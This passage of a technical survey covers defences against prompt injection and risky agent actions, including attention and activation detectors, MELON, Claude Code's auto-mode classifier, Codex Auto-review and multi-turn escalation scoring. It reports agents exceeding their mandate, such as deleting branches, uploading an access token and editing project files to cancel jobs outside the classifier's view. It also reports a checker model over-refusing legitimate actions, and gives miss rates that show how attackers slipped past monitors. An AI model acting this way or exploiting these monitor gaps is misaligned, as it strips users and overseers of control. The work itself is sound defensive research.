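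Hung and colleagues also argued that the chosen heads carry over to any dataset. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on the same five models after correcting a bug in the original code. They compared Attention Tracker with their own variant, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one the weight

*w* = (*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / (*σ*²ₐ + *σ*²ᵦ),

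apart from a small stabilising term. Here *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the share of attention that the head gives the instruction, under attack (*a*) and on benign text (*b*). The table gives average AUROC, first with the heads or weights fitted to the GPT-4 sentences and then with a fit to training examples from each test set's own source.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, GPT-4 sentences | AttnDA, GPT-4 sentences | Attention Tracker, own source | AttnDA, own source |
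|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short single prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Emails from an attack contest | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (banking and Slack) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than chance. The tool results are long and structured, and the focus scores of benign and attacked inputs overlapped. In the smallest model, 42% of the attention heads attended more to the user's instruction under attack, the opposite of the distraction effect. AttnDA can use these heads, which Attention Tracker discards. With only 51 AgentDojo samples, the exact figures are uncertain, but fitting AttnDA to the kind of data the agent handles clearly helped.

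Kawasaki and Lee also tried including the correlations between heads, as the full Mahalanobis distance does. With the smallest model trained on AgentDojo, this raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92 on AgentDojo but cut it from 0.84 to 0.41 on InjecAgent. In the office example, the correlation exposed the odd session, but with hundreds of heads and a few dozen samples, many of the estimated correlations probably hold only for those samples.

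Like AlignSentinel, the method requires access to the model's internals. Storing the full attention maps raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, though a version that kept only the last token's attention weights should need much less.

### Activations before and after reading

TaskTracker looks at the main model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded the last token's activations once when the model had read only the user's task, and again when it had also read the outside text. The detector works on the difference,

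Δ = Act(task and text) − Act(task).

The model's representation of its task should change little when it reads text that contains only data. If the text contains an instruction, the difference between the representations before and after should show that the model's task now includes something else. Both readings use a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but the software never has the model generate the list.

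One version trains a linear classifier on Δ. The other trains a small network to map the readings so that a task lies close to the same task with clean text and far from the same task with text containing a planted instruction, then applies a threshold to the distance. The planted instructions in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, so the detector was not trained on attacks. It was trained on labelled insertions, however, so it is as much a supervised probe as an anomaly detector.

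TaskTracker's linear version reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 with each of six open models on attacks absent from the training data. Its score fell to 0.934 on a harder private test set that included long documents, several languages and text made up largely of code or symbols. On the same set, the first Prompt Guard scored 0.728 and a commercial classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. Retraining TaskTracker on such data raised its score to 0.989.

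TaskTracker reacts to instructions whether or not the model follows them. Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances for injections that Llama, Mixtral and other models carried out and for injections they ignored. A detector like this should have trouble with the helpful instructions that tools return, and in the AlignSentinel comparison TaskTracker flagged a fifth of the benign tool results.

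*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the toughest test, a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. Kawasaki and Lee's contest emails came from it. The participants knew how the defences worked, could retry without penalty and learned after each attempt whether the detector had flagged it. The organisers strengthened the defences before a second phase. For each detector, the table shows how many of the emails that triggered the sending tool it missed, and how many of 1,000 real emails from the former energy company Enron it flagged.

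| Detector | Missed, first phase | Missed, second phase | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft text classifier (two versions) | 32–40% | 51–58% | 0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 14B | 24% | 10% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 5% | 1% | not reported |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 14B | 12% | under 1% | 5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 1% | 4% | 5.0% |

The miss rates and the Enron rates may come from different thresholds, so a row may not describe a single setting. The ranking still makes sense, because many of the attack emails read like ordinary office requests. A classifier that sees only the text can hardly tell them apart from real ones, while TaskTracker also measures how the text affects the model. In the first phase, teams that eventually succeeded averaged 89 failed attempts against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge.

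Evading detection also seems to make an attack less effective. In the first phase, the sending tool ran in 19% of the detected submissions but only 4% of the undetected ones. Part of that gap may come from participants who sent harmless messages to see how the detectors responded.

### Running the agent without its user

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects diversion from the agent's actions. If a user asks for a summary of the inbox and the agent tries to transfer money, the transfer probably depends on something in the inbox and hardly at all on the request. MELON therefore runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it. If both runs propose nearly the same tool call, MELON stops the agent before the call executes.

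The two runs may reach the planted task at different steps, because the original agent often finishes the user's task first. MELON therefore keeps every call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It converts the calls into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the body, which can differ between runs.

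The main test used AgentDojo, with 629 attack cases and four fixed injection styles. These are the results for GPT-4o, with those under attack averaged over the four styles.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 69% | 16% | – |
| DeBERTa classifier | 38% | 21% | 2.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81% | 21% | 1.3% | 0% |
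| MELON | 68% | 59% | 0.2% | 9% |

The judge and MELON both stopped nearly all attacks, but the judge ended a run whenever it detected an injection, even one the agent would have ignored. MELON intervenes only when the agent is about to act on an injection, so the agent completed far more of the users' tasks with MELON. Most of the injections failed without any defence, so the attack success rates understate how often each defence missed an attack that would have worked. The most effective style of injection succeeded 51% of the time against the undefended agent and just under 1% against MELON, so MELON missed roughly 2% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

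All nine of MELON's false alarms occurred when users had told the agent to carry out instructions stored elsewhere, such as the tasks on a to-do list. Zhu and colleagues rightly regard these cases as real security risks, but a company whose customers use to-do lists this way would still have to count them as false alarms. MELON's second run also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

Across three models, 66 attacks using the most effective style got past MELON. In 48 of these, the harm was in what the agent said, such as persuading the user to buy something expensive, and MELON compares only tool calls. In another ten, the masked run fetched information that the original agent already had, so the calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the agent made up either the information or a tool.

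The paper calls the defence provable because of a version that averages *n* masked runs with different neutral requests. If attacks have an expected similarity *μ* above the threshold *θ*, Hoeffding's inequality limits the miss rate to

exp(−2*n*(*μ* − *θ*)²).

With *μ* = 0.7, *θ* = 0.5 and 100 runs, the limit is about 0.03%. This holds only for attacks that produce matching calls on average. An attack that works through words alone produces none, regardless of the number of runs. The tests also used fixed attack templates, so they don't show how MELON would perform against persistent human attackers like those in the email contest.

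### Whole sequences of actions

MELON compares individual calls, while other researchers have tried to find anomalies in an agent's trajectory, meaning its full sequence of steps. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports the most informative results on the basic method, and they are negative. It averaged the embeddings of each trajectory's steps and ran three standard outlier detectors on the result. F1 stayed below 0.70. On a test set that was half anomalies, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

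Averaging explains much of this, because one malicious step in a trajectory of 20 makes up only a twentieth of the average, so the trajectory still looks normal. Training a model to match each trajectory with the task it was meant to serve raised F1 to about 0.82. However, the improvement didn't generalize well to trajectories in other formats, and the model still didn't take the order of the steps into account. The developers then switched to a design that reads the steps in sequence.

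*TrajAD* (2026) trains a detector to find the step at which a run goes wrong, so that software can halt the agent before the next step. It creates training data by altering successful runs and letting them continue from the altered step. The trained detector recognised the resulting anomalies better than general-purpose models, which struggled. However, the altered runs mostly resemble an agent making mistakes, and an agent that competently follows a planted instruction may make none. MELON's evidence is more useful for security because its test included real injections.

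### Unusual traffic that is harmless

All these signals can react to text unrelated to an attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral summarise 1,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are naturally full of instructions. The average TaskTracker distance for these harmless conversations was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for injected text. A firmer prompt telling the model to ignore instructions inside the conversation lowered the average to 0.54, so rewording the operator's prompt can change what counts as normal.

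A low overall false-positive rate can also hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of benign messages are in a language that the benign sample barely covered, and the detector flags 30% of those messages. These false positives add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate, which could still be 1%. New customers, longer documents and a redesigned tool can cause the same problem. Separate baselines for each language or product help where there is enough traffic to build them, but a new account has no history to compare against.

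For these reasons, an anomaly score is often better for ordering a review queue than for blocking. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails a day and ten are attacks. If the Phi-4 version's first-phase miss rate and Enron false-positive rate held for these emails, it would flag about nine attacks and 569 ordinary emails, and automatic blocking would lose all 569. A reviewer could start with the highest scores and stop when time runs out. AUROC indicates how long the search would take. At an AUROC of 0.99, about 100 ordinary emails would rank above each attack on average. At 0.934, TaskTracker's score on unfamiliar data before retraining, about 660 would.

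Ranking sessions for review works when the review can happen later, such as when searching yesterday's sessions for a new kind of attack. It is too slow for an agent that is about to send money. In that case, the detector has to hold the action before it runs, which is easier to justify when it flags a particular call, as MELON does, than when it only flags the session as unusual.

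## Checking an agent's actions against the user's request

MELON decides whether to hold a tool call by running the agent a second time without the user's request. A more direct check is to show another model the request and the proposed call, and ask it whether the request accounts for the call. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the minutes of a residents' meeting, and the assistant then tries to share the whole folder with an outside address. The sentence in the minutes that caused this may read like ordinary committee business, so a detector that screens incoming text may well have let it through. The call is easier to judge because summarising the minutes doesn't require sharing the folder.

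This kind of check doesn't depend on knowing why the agent went wrong. Anthropic lists four possible causes: an injection, an honest mistake, a model with goals of its own, and overeagerness, in which the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow. The company's internal log includes two incidents that happened without an attacker. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

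The check compares every action with the user's request, but people rarely spell out everything they are permitting. It also does little when the user is the attacker, because the harmful action is then what the user asked for.

### The three tiers of auto mode

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users approved 93% of these prompts by Anthropic's count in March 2026 and 97% by its count in August, which suggests that many users click without reading. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Auto mode began as an option in March, and by November it was the default for new terminal sessions.

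The detector that scans tool results leaves suspicious text in place. It only adds a warning for the main model to distrust the text and return to the user's request, so a false alarm at this point does the user little harm.

The main model's proposed actions fall into three tiers. The software allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions covered by narrow permissions the user set up in advance. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, the creation of subagents and file operations outside the project.

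Many users had already weakened the manual prompts by writing standing permissions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, often broad enough to run any code. Auto mode suspends the broad permissions because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

The classifier first gives a single-token yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. Under its prompt, the classifier judges a command by what it would do, so a script that assembles a deletion counts as a deletion. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch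 of them.

### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's own prose. It can often detect a conflict with the user's request without them. For example, if a planted instruction leads the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside website, the classifier can recognize that the upload conflicts with the request without seeing the instruction.

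Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier can't always tell where the details of an action came from. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, and it can't read the earlier query result that would show whose job it is.

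In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing tool results affects a model's checks. They gave nine models the same 227 recorded actions and varied what the models could read about each one. When the request stated exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the cancellations that broke this rule if they couldn't see tool results and 4% if they could. Across all the kinds of task in the test, seeing tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%.

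Tool results helped only when the request stated such a rule. With the users' original, vaguer requests, the average miss rate was 58% without tool results and 62% with them. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't help if the user never said to leave colleagues' jobs alone. This may also explain why Anthropic saw no benefit from including the results, since its test used real requests. Yang and colleagues didn't show the models any planted text, so their experiment measures the effect of losing the information in tool results, but not how much protection hiding it provides.

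In some cases, Anthropic has since started giving the classifier selected facts instead of raw tool results. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether a code upload is going to a public or a private repository. By November 2026, customers could also use a small program of their own to attach notes to a tool result, and the classifier reads the notes but not the result. An outsider has much less chance to insert text into these facts and notes than into a web page. However, someone has to work out in advance which facts will matter, and only the customer can supply some of them, such as who owns a job on the company's own cluster.

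### When one agent hands work to another

Auto mode checks a subagent's task description before the subagent starts, while the record still shows that the main agent chose the task. It can refuse to start the subagent.

Each of the subagent's actions goes through the same tiers as the main agent's. A subagent with a harmless task can still read a page containing injected instructions partway through, so the classifier also reviews its actions and final report when it finishes. If something looks wrong, the software delivers the report with a security warning at the top. This is a weaker response than refusing to start the subagent, but the actions have already happened, and discarding the report would also discard any sound work in it. Later versions of Claude Code also review messages between agents.

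### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic's reported 0.4% false-positive rate and 17% miss rate are for the classifier's two checks combined. The table also shows the rates after the quick check alone and the results on a third set of actions, which were synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. The overeager actions came from real sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

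| Actions | Error measured | After the quick check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cut wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40. It also let through 39 of the data leaks and about five of the overeager actions that the quick check had caught.

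The 17% is the miss rate for overeager agents, so it doesn't measure the share of injections that get through. An overeager action is related to the task and looks like reasonable problem-solving, while an injected one often has nothing to do with the task. The synthetic leaks are closer to what an attacker would want, but Anthropic generated them, so how informative the 5.7% is depends on how realistic they are.

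In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as overwriting a shared history or deleting something, but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user had said to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In others, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no version that was better overall.

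The rules in force by November 2026 are stricter about what counts as consent. According to Anthropic, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Permission to force-push alone isn't enough, and an approval normally covers one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user withdraws it. However, the classifier finds these statements by rereading the conversation, and the software shortens long conversations to save space, so a prohibition can be lost when the message containing it is removed. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee. It hasn't published a new miss rate for overeager actions under the stricter rules, so it's unclear how much they reduce the earlier rate of 17%.

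### Human reviewers as the comparison

Anthropic concedes that a user who reads every command carefully may do better than a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions, but it argues for auto mode on the grounds that few people read them carefully. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%) when given the same ones.

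| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the pair would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

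The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, and a developer guarding a live database would presumably look more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also gives no figures for harmless commands in this study. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% should be read alongside the false-positive rate from March, although that rate came from different data and an earlier version of the classifier.

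In a second comparison, Anthropic had a model grade sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

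These percentages describe flagged sessions, which are a small and unusual part of all use. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to manually review actions that change important production systems, so the manual group probably included more work that could cause serious harm. The gap is consistent with auto mode being safer, but some of it may reflect who chose which mode. The human study is stronger evidence because every tester and the classifier judged the same commands. Neither comparison involved an attacker, so Anthropic turned to two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, for tests that did.

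### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent researchers got much worse results from auto mode. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it in April on 128 requests for routine operations work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, clearing out stored files and deleting branches. Every request had a clear goal, but the requests varied in how precisely they named the targets, how much the action could affect and how risky the system was. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to act on for each request.

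The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the key allowed. Ji and colleagues give a plausible range of 74% to 87%. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions (37%) were edits to files inside the project, which the software allows without running the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the violations and blocked 32% of the legitimate actions among the 160 it checked.

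The agent edited the files because it couldn't find the command it expected, not as an attempt at evasion. The simulated systems kept their records in project files, so the agent changed the records directly. On the tasks that involved clearing out stored files, where this happened most, auto mode missed 93% of the violations. Real clusters don't usually let an agent cancel a job by editing a text file, so the simulation probably exaggerates the problem. But the problem isn't purely an artefact of the simulation, because many companies keep their server configuration in a code repository, where an edit can later change a live system. Version control guards against this only if somebody reviews the edit before it takes effect.

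By November, Anthropic had narrowed this gap. The classifier now checks edits to certain protected files, and it blocks commits and pushes that would leak secrets or make the next deployment expose more. Other edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier.

The classifier did much worse here than on Anthropic's 52 overeager actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload. The November study by Yang and colleagues helps explain it. They ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code and two other programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and collected 143 actions outside the permitted scope. Of these, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files,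 but the request never mentioned ownership.

Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the permitted owner, environment and component, and resubmitted the same actions to each product's checker.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
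| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Missed violations and false alarms both fell, which changing a threshold cannot achieve. The percentages for Claude Code are rough because they rest on only 24 violations, of which its classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 on three separate passes. The added sentences also came directly from the answer key, and a real user's statement of the limits would leave gaps.

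Under Anthropic's own policy, a vague request does not authorise a destructive action, so I don't think the lack of a stated rule excuses the checkers.

One example of what auto mode should block is an agent that is told "cancel my job", searches the cluster and picks the job with the closest name. Many of the benchmark's cases are similar. With the original requests, none of the three checkers blocked violations and legitimate actions at significantly different rates.

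Replacing the checker with a stronger model didn't solve this. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more violations with a stronger checker. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests for a reasoned decision, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an action outside the scope. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. For a company whose agents do the same kind of work every day, writing down who owns what may help more than a better classifier. All of these violations came from honest requests, so the study doesn't measure how many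 injected actions the checkers would miss.

### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox wall

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and cuts off the network. Its checker, Auto-review, runs only when Codex needs approval for an action that reaches outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

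Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer reads shortened tool results and can look things up. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected actions that ran outside code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those misses too minor to matter. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to offer guarantees.

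This result differs sharply from the 92% miss rate in Yang and colleagues' test, even allowing for the different reviewer model and much vaguer requests. Some of the remaining errors come from how Codex combines its ratings of how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, the reviewer rated 30 violations as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually noting that the effect was small or reversible. These errors differ from those of Anthropic's classifier, which tended to recognise the danger but misjudge whether the user had consented.

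### A check that developers can add themselves

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a similar check in Guardrails, a toolkit for developers building their own agents. A language model compares each tool call with the user's goal before the call runs, then does the same with the result. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money, the check stops the transfer. It would also flag a weather result that included the user's bank balance. Reading the results lets the check catch leaked data that Claude Code's classifier would never receive, but it also exposes the checking model to any instructions planted in them.

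In 2025, OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action or result. The newer test uses 1,046 conversations from AgentDojo and 537 synthetic attacks. The delays are the same in both editions of the documentation.

| Checking model | Recall at 1% FPR, 2025 test | Recall at 1% FPR, newer test | Median delay | 95th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
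| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 98.6% | 0% | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 0% | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.8% | 0% | 5.9 s | 9.0 s |
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 58% | 4.0 s | 6.7 s |

The zeros come mostly from the small benign sample. The newer test has only 97 benign conversations, so a single false alarm exceeds the 1% limit. The threshold therefore has to be higher than every benign conversation's score, and if one of them gets the highest confidence the model gives, no attack can score above it. The default model still has an AUROC of 0.99, and its precision at 95% recall implies about two false alarms among the 97, or a false-positive rate of around 2%. The test is too small to show how the check behaves at a 1% false-positive rate, let alone at the 0.4% that Anthropic reports for auto mode. Measuring rates that low takes thousands of benign conversations.

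The delay matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because it recurs with each tool call. An agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check before and after each, would wait about a minute for GPT-4.1 mini and nearly three minutes for GPT-5 if the checks ran one after another. OpenAI found that leaving out the model's written explanation cut the median delay by 40% on average without hurting detection, and the software now omits it by default. Claude Code limits the delay by skipping the classifier for file reads and project edits, which is how the edits in Ji and colleagues' test escaped review.

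### Chrome's critic

Google Chrome's User Alignment Critic receives less information than any of these checkers, only metadata about each proposed action. In the design Parker described in December 2025, when the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. Google has since described the critic as a gatekeeper for Chrome's auto browse feature, working on the same principle.

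When the planning model tries to open a site that isn't yet on the task's list, a variant of the critic first checks whether the site is relevant. An agent shopping for a T-shirt would have no reason to open the user's webmail, so this check could stop a planted instruction to copy something from the inbox before the agent had read any private data. When the model composes a web address itself, Chrome applies a fixed rule and accepts only known, public addresses, because an address can carry private information out.

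Parker gives no miss rate or false-positive rate for the critic, so it can't be ranked against the checkers in Claude Code and Codex. The job-cancellation results suggest it might struggle when the metadata lacks detail. If the metadata shows only that the agent is pressing a button on a shop's checkout page, the critic can't distinguish an order for one shirt from an order for ten. Chrome's agent is supposed to pause before a purchase, payment or message for confirmation from the user, who can see the page.

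## Following risk across the turns of a conversation

A check on the agent's actions compares them with the user's request, so it can't detect a user who gradually turns that request into something harmful. In the crime-novel conversation described earlier, the eighth message only asks for a version of the letter addressed to a real person. A detector that scores each message alone has almost no evidence of harm, because the swindler, the letter and the model's agreement to write it are all in earlier turns. A threshold low enough to flag this message would also flag harmless requests, such as one to address a party invitation to an aunt.

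A detector for gradual escalation therefore has to keep some information from earlier turns. It can keep as little as one running total or as much as the full transcript, and the choice affects both how much computation it needs and the kinds of mistakes it makes.

### Safety over fifty replies

The main model's own refusals also become less reliable in long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

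For short conversations, the software generated two alternatives for every message and labelled all the replies in the resulting tree, up to the sixth reply. It repeated this with ten random seeds. For long conversations, it followed 2,500 single paths per model and request, up to the 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
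|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within the first six replies. The simulated user's messages tended to look safer over time. For much of the second half of the long conversations, Llama Guard labelled about half or more of these messages as safe, while the replies kept getting worse. A detector that read only those later messages would often have found nothing to flag.

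The study measured persistence more than gradual escalation. Its simulated user opened with a plainly harmful request, which a detector on the first message might well have caught. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so some later failures may have built on earlier ones. Salmani and Lewis used only two requests and one automated judge, and they acknowledge that a hostile history may have influenced the judge's labels. The percentages may not hold for other models, but the results are a good reason to consider earlier turns when screening a later one.

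### Giving a judge the whole transcript

The simplest way to include the history is to paste the entire conversation into a judge's prompt. The amount of computation grows quickly with length, because standard attention compares every token with every other token. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 turns of 256 tokens each. Processed together, these 6,144 tokens form about 37.7 million token pairs in each layer of the network, compared with about 1.6 million if the turns are processed separately. A judge that runs after every turn also has to reprocess the earlier turns each time, unless the software stores its earlier computations.

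More text can also make the verdict worse. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models either the full conversation or only its last five turns, and none did better with the full conversation. With only the last five turns, Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51 and GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The other two models' scores changed by 0.02 or less. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless early turns dilute the signal. A five-turn window reduces this dilution but drops any clues from earlier turns.

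Dilution doesn't affect every judge equally. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), GPT-4o-mini read complete eight-turn conversations and separated attacks from benign conversations almost perfectly. The conversations were short and synthetic, so the result doesn't show how the judge would handle fifty turns.

### Adding up weak signals

A much cheaper method keeps the per-message detector and adds up its scores. The standard technique is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to notice when a process has shifted. Suppose a detector gives six consecutive messages scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. With a single-message threshold of 0.60, it flags none of them. The cumulative version subtracts an allowance for ordinary traffic, here 0.25, from each score *x*(*t*) and adds the rest to a running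 total:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − 0.25).

The total starts at zero and can't become negative, so a long harmless opening doesn't offset later risk. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 0.48.

| Turn | Score | Score minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 (alarm) |
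| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth turn. It can also sound when a user hasn't escalated anything. Suppose a network administrator is discussing security with the same assistant, and every message scores 0.30 because of its vocabulary. Each turn adds 0.05 to the total, which reaches 0.50 at the tenth turn and sets off the alarm.

Raising the allowance to 0.30 would keep the administrator's total at zero and delay the alarm in the first conversation by only one turn, to the sixth. A colleague whose messages score 0.35 would then set off the alarm at the tenth turn instead. Whatever the allowance, a benign user whose messages consistently score above it will set off the alarm if the conversation is long enough.

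In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a working detector around this technique. A small network reads the main model's internal activations at each turn and estimates a risk *r*. The detector converts *r* to log-odds, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), so that very confident scores count for more, and uses the benign average as the allowance. When the total approaches the alarm level, another small network predicts the next three turns twice, once with messages typical of attacks and once with benign ones. If the two predictions differ sharply, the detector raises the alarm early.

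On the main test set, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.9%. Without the cumulative sum, it caught 93.8% with a false-positive rate of 13.8%. The sum filters out isolated spikes, although a stricter threshold might have produced part of this trade-off. The test was very unlikely to reveal the administrator's problem, because the attacks averaged about five turns, the benign conversations were of similar length, and Yan and colleagues regenerated any benign conversation in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn.

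Averaging the scores would avoid this slow build-up but create a worse problem. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that a weighted average of the turn scores can never exceed the highest single score. If every message scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the user can continue indefinitely. Corll's formula instead starts from the highest score and adds a bonus for persistence:

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + other bonuses.

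A conversation with four turns at 0.5 scores 0.95, well above the threshold. One with a single match at 0.3 in four turns scores about 0.41, which is low enough to pass. The other bonuses apply when a conversation has matches of several kinds, steadily rising scores or near-repeats of the same message.

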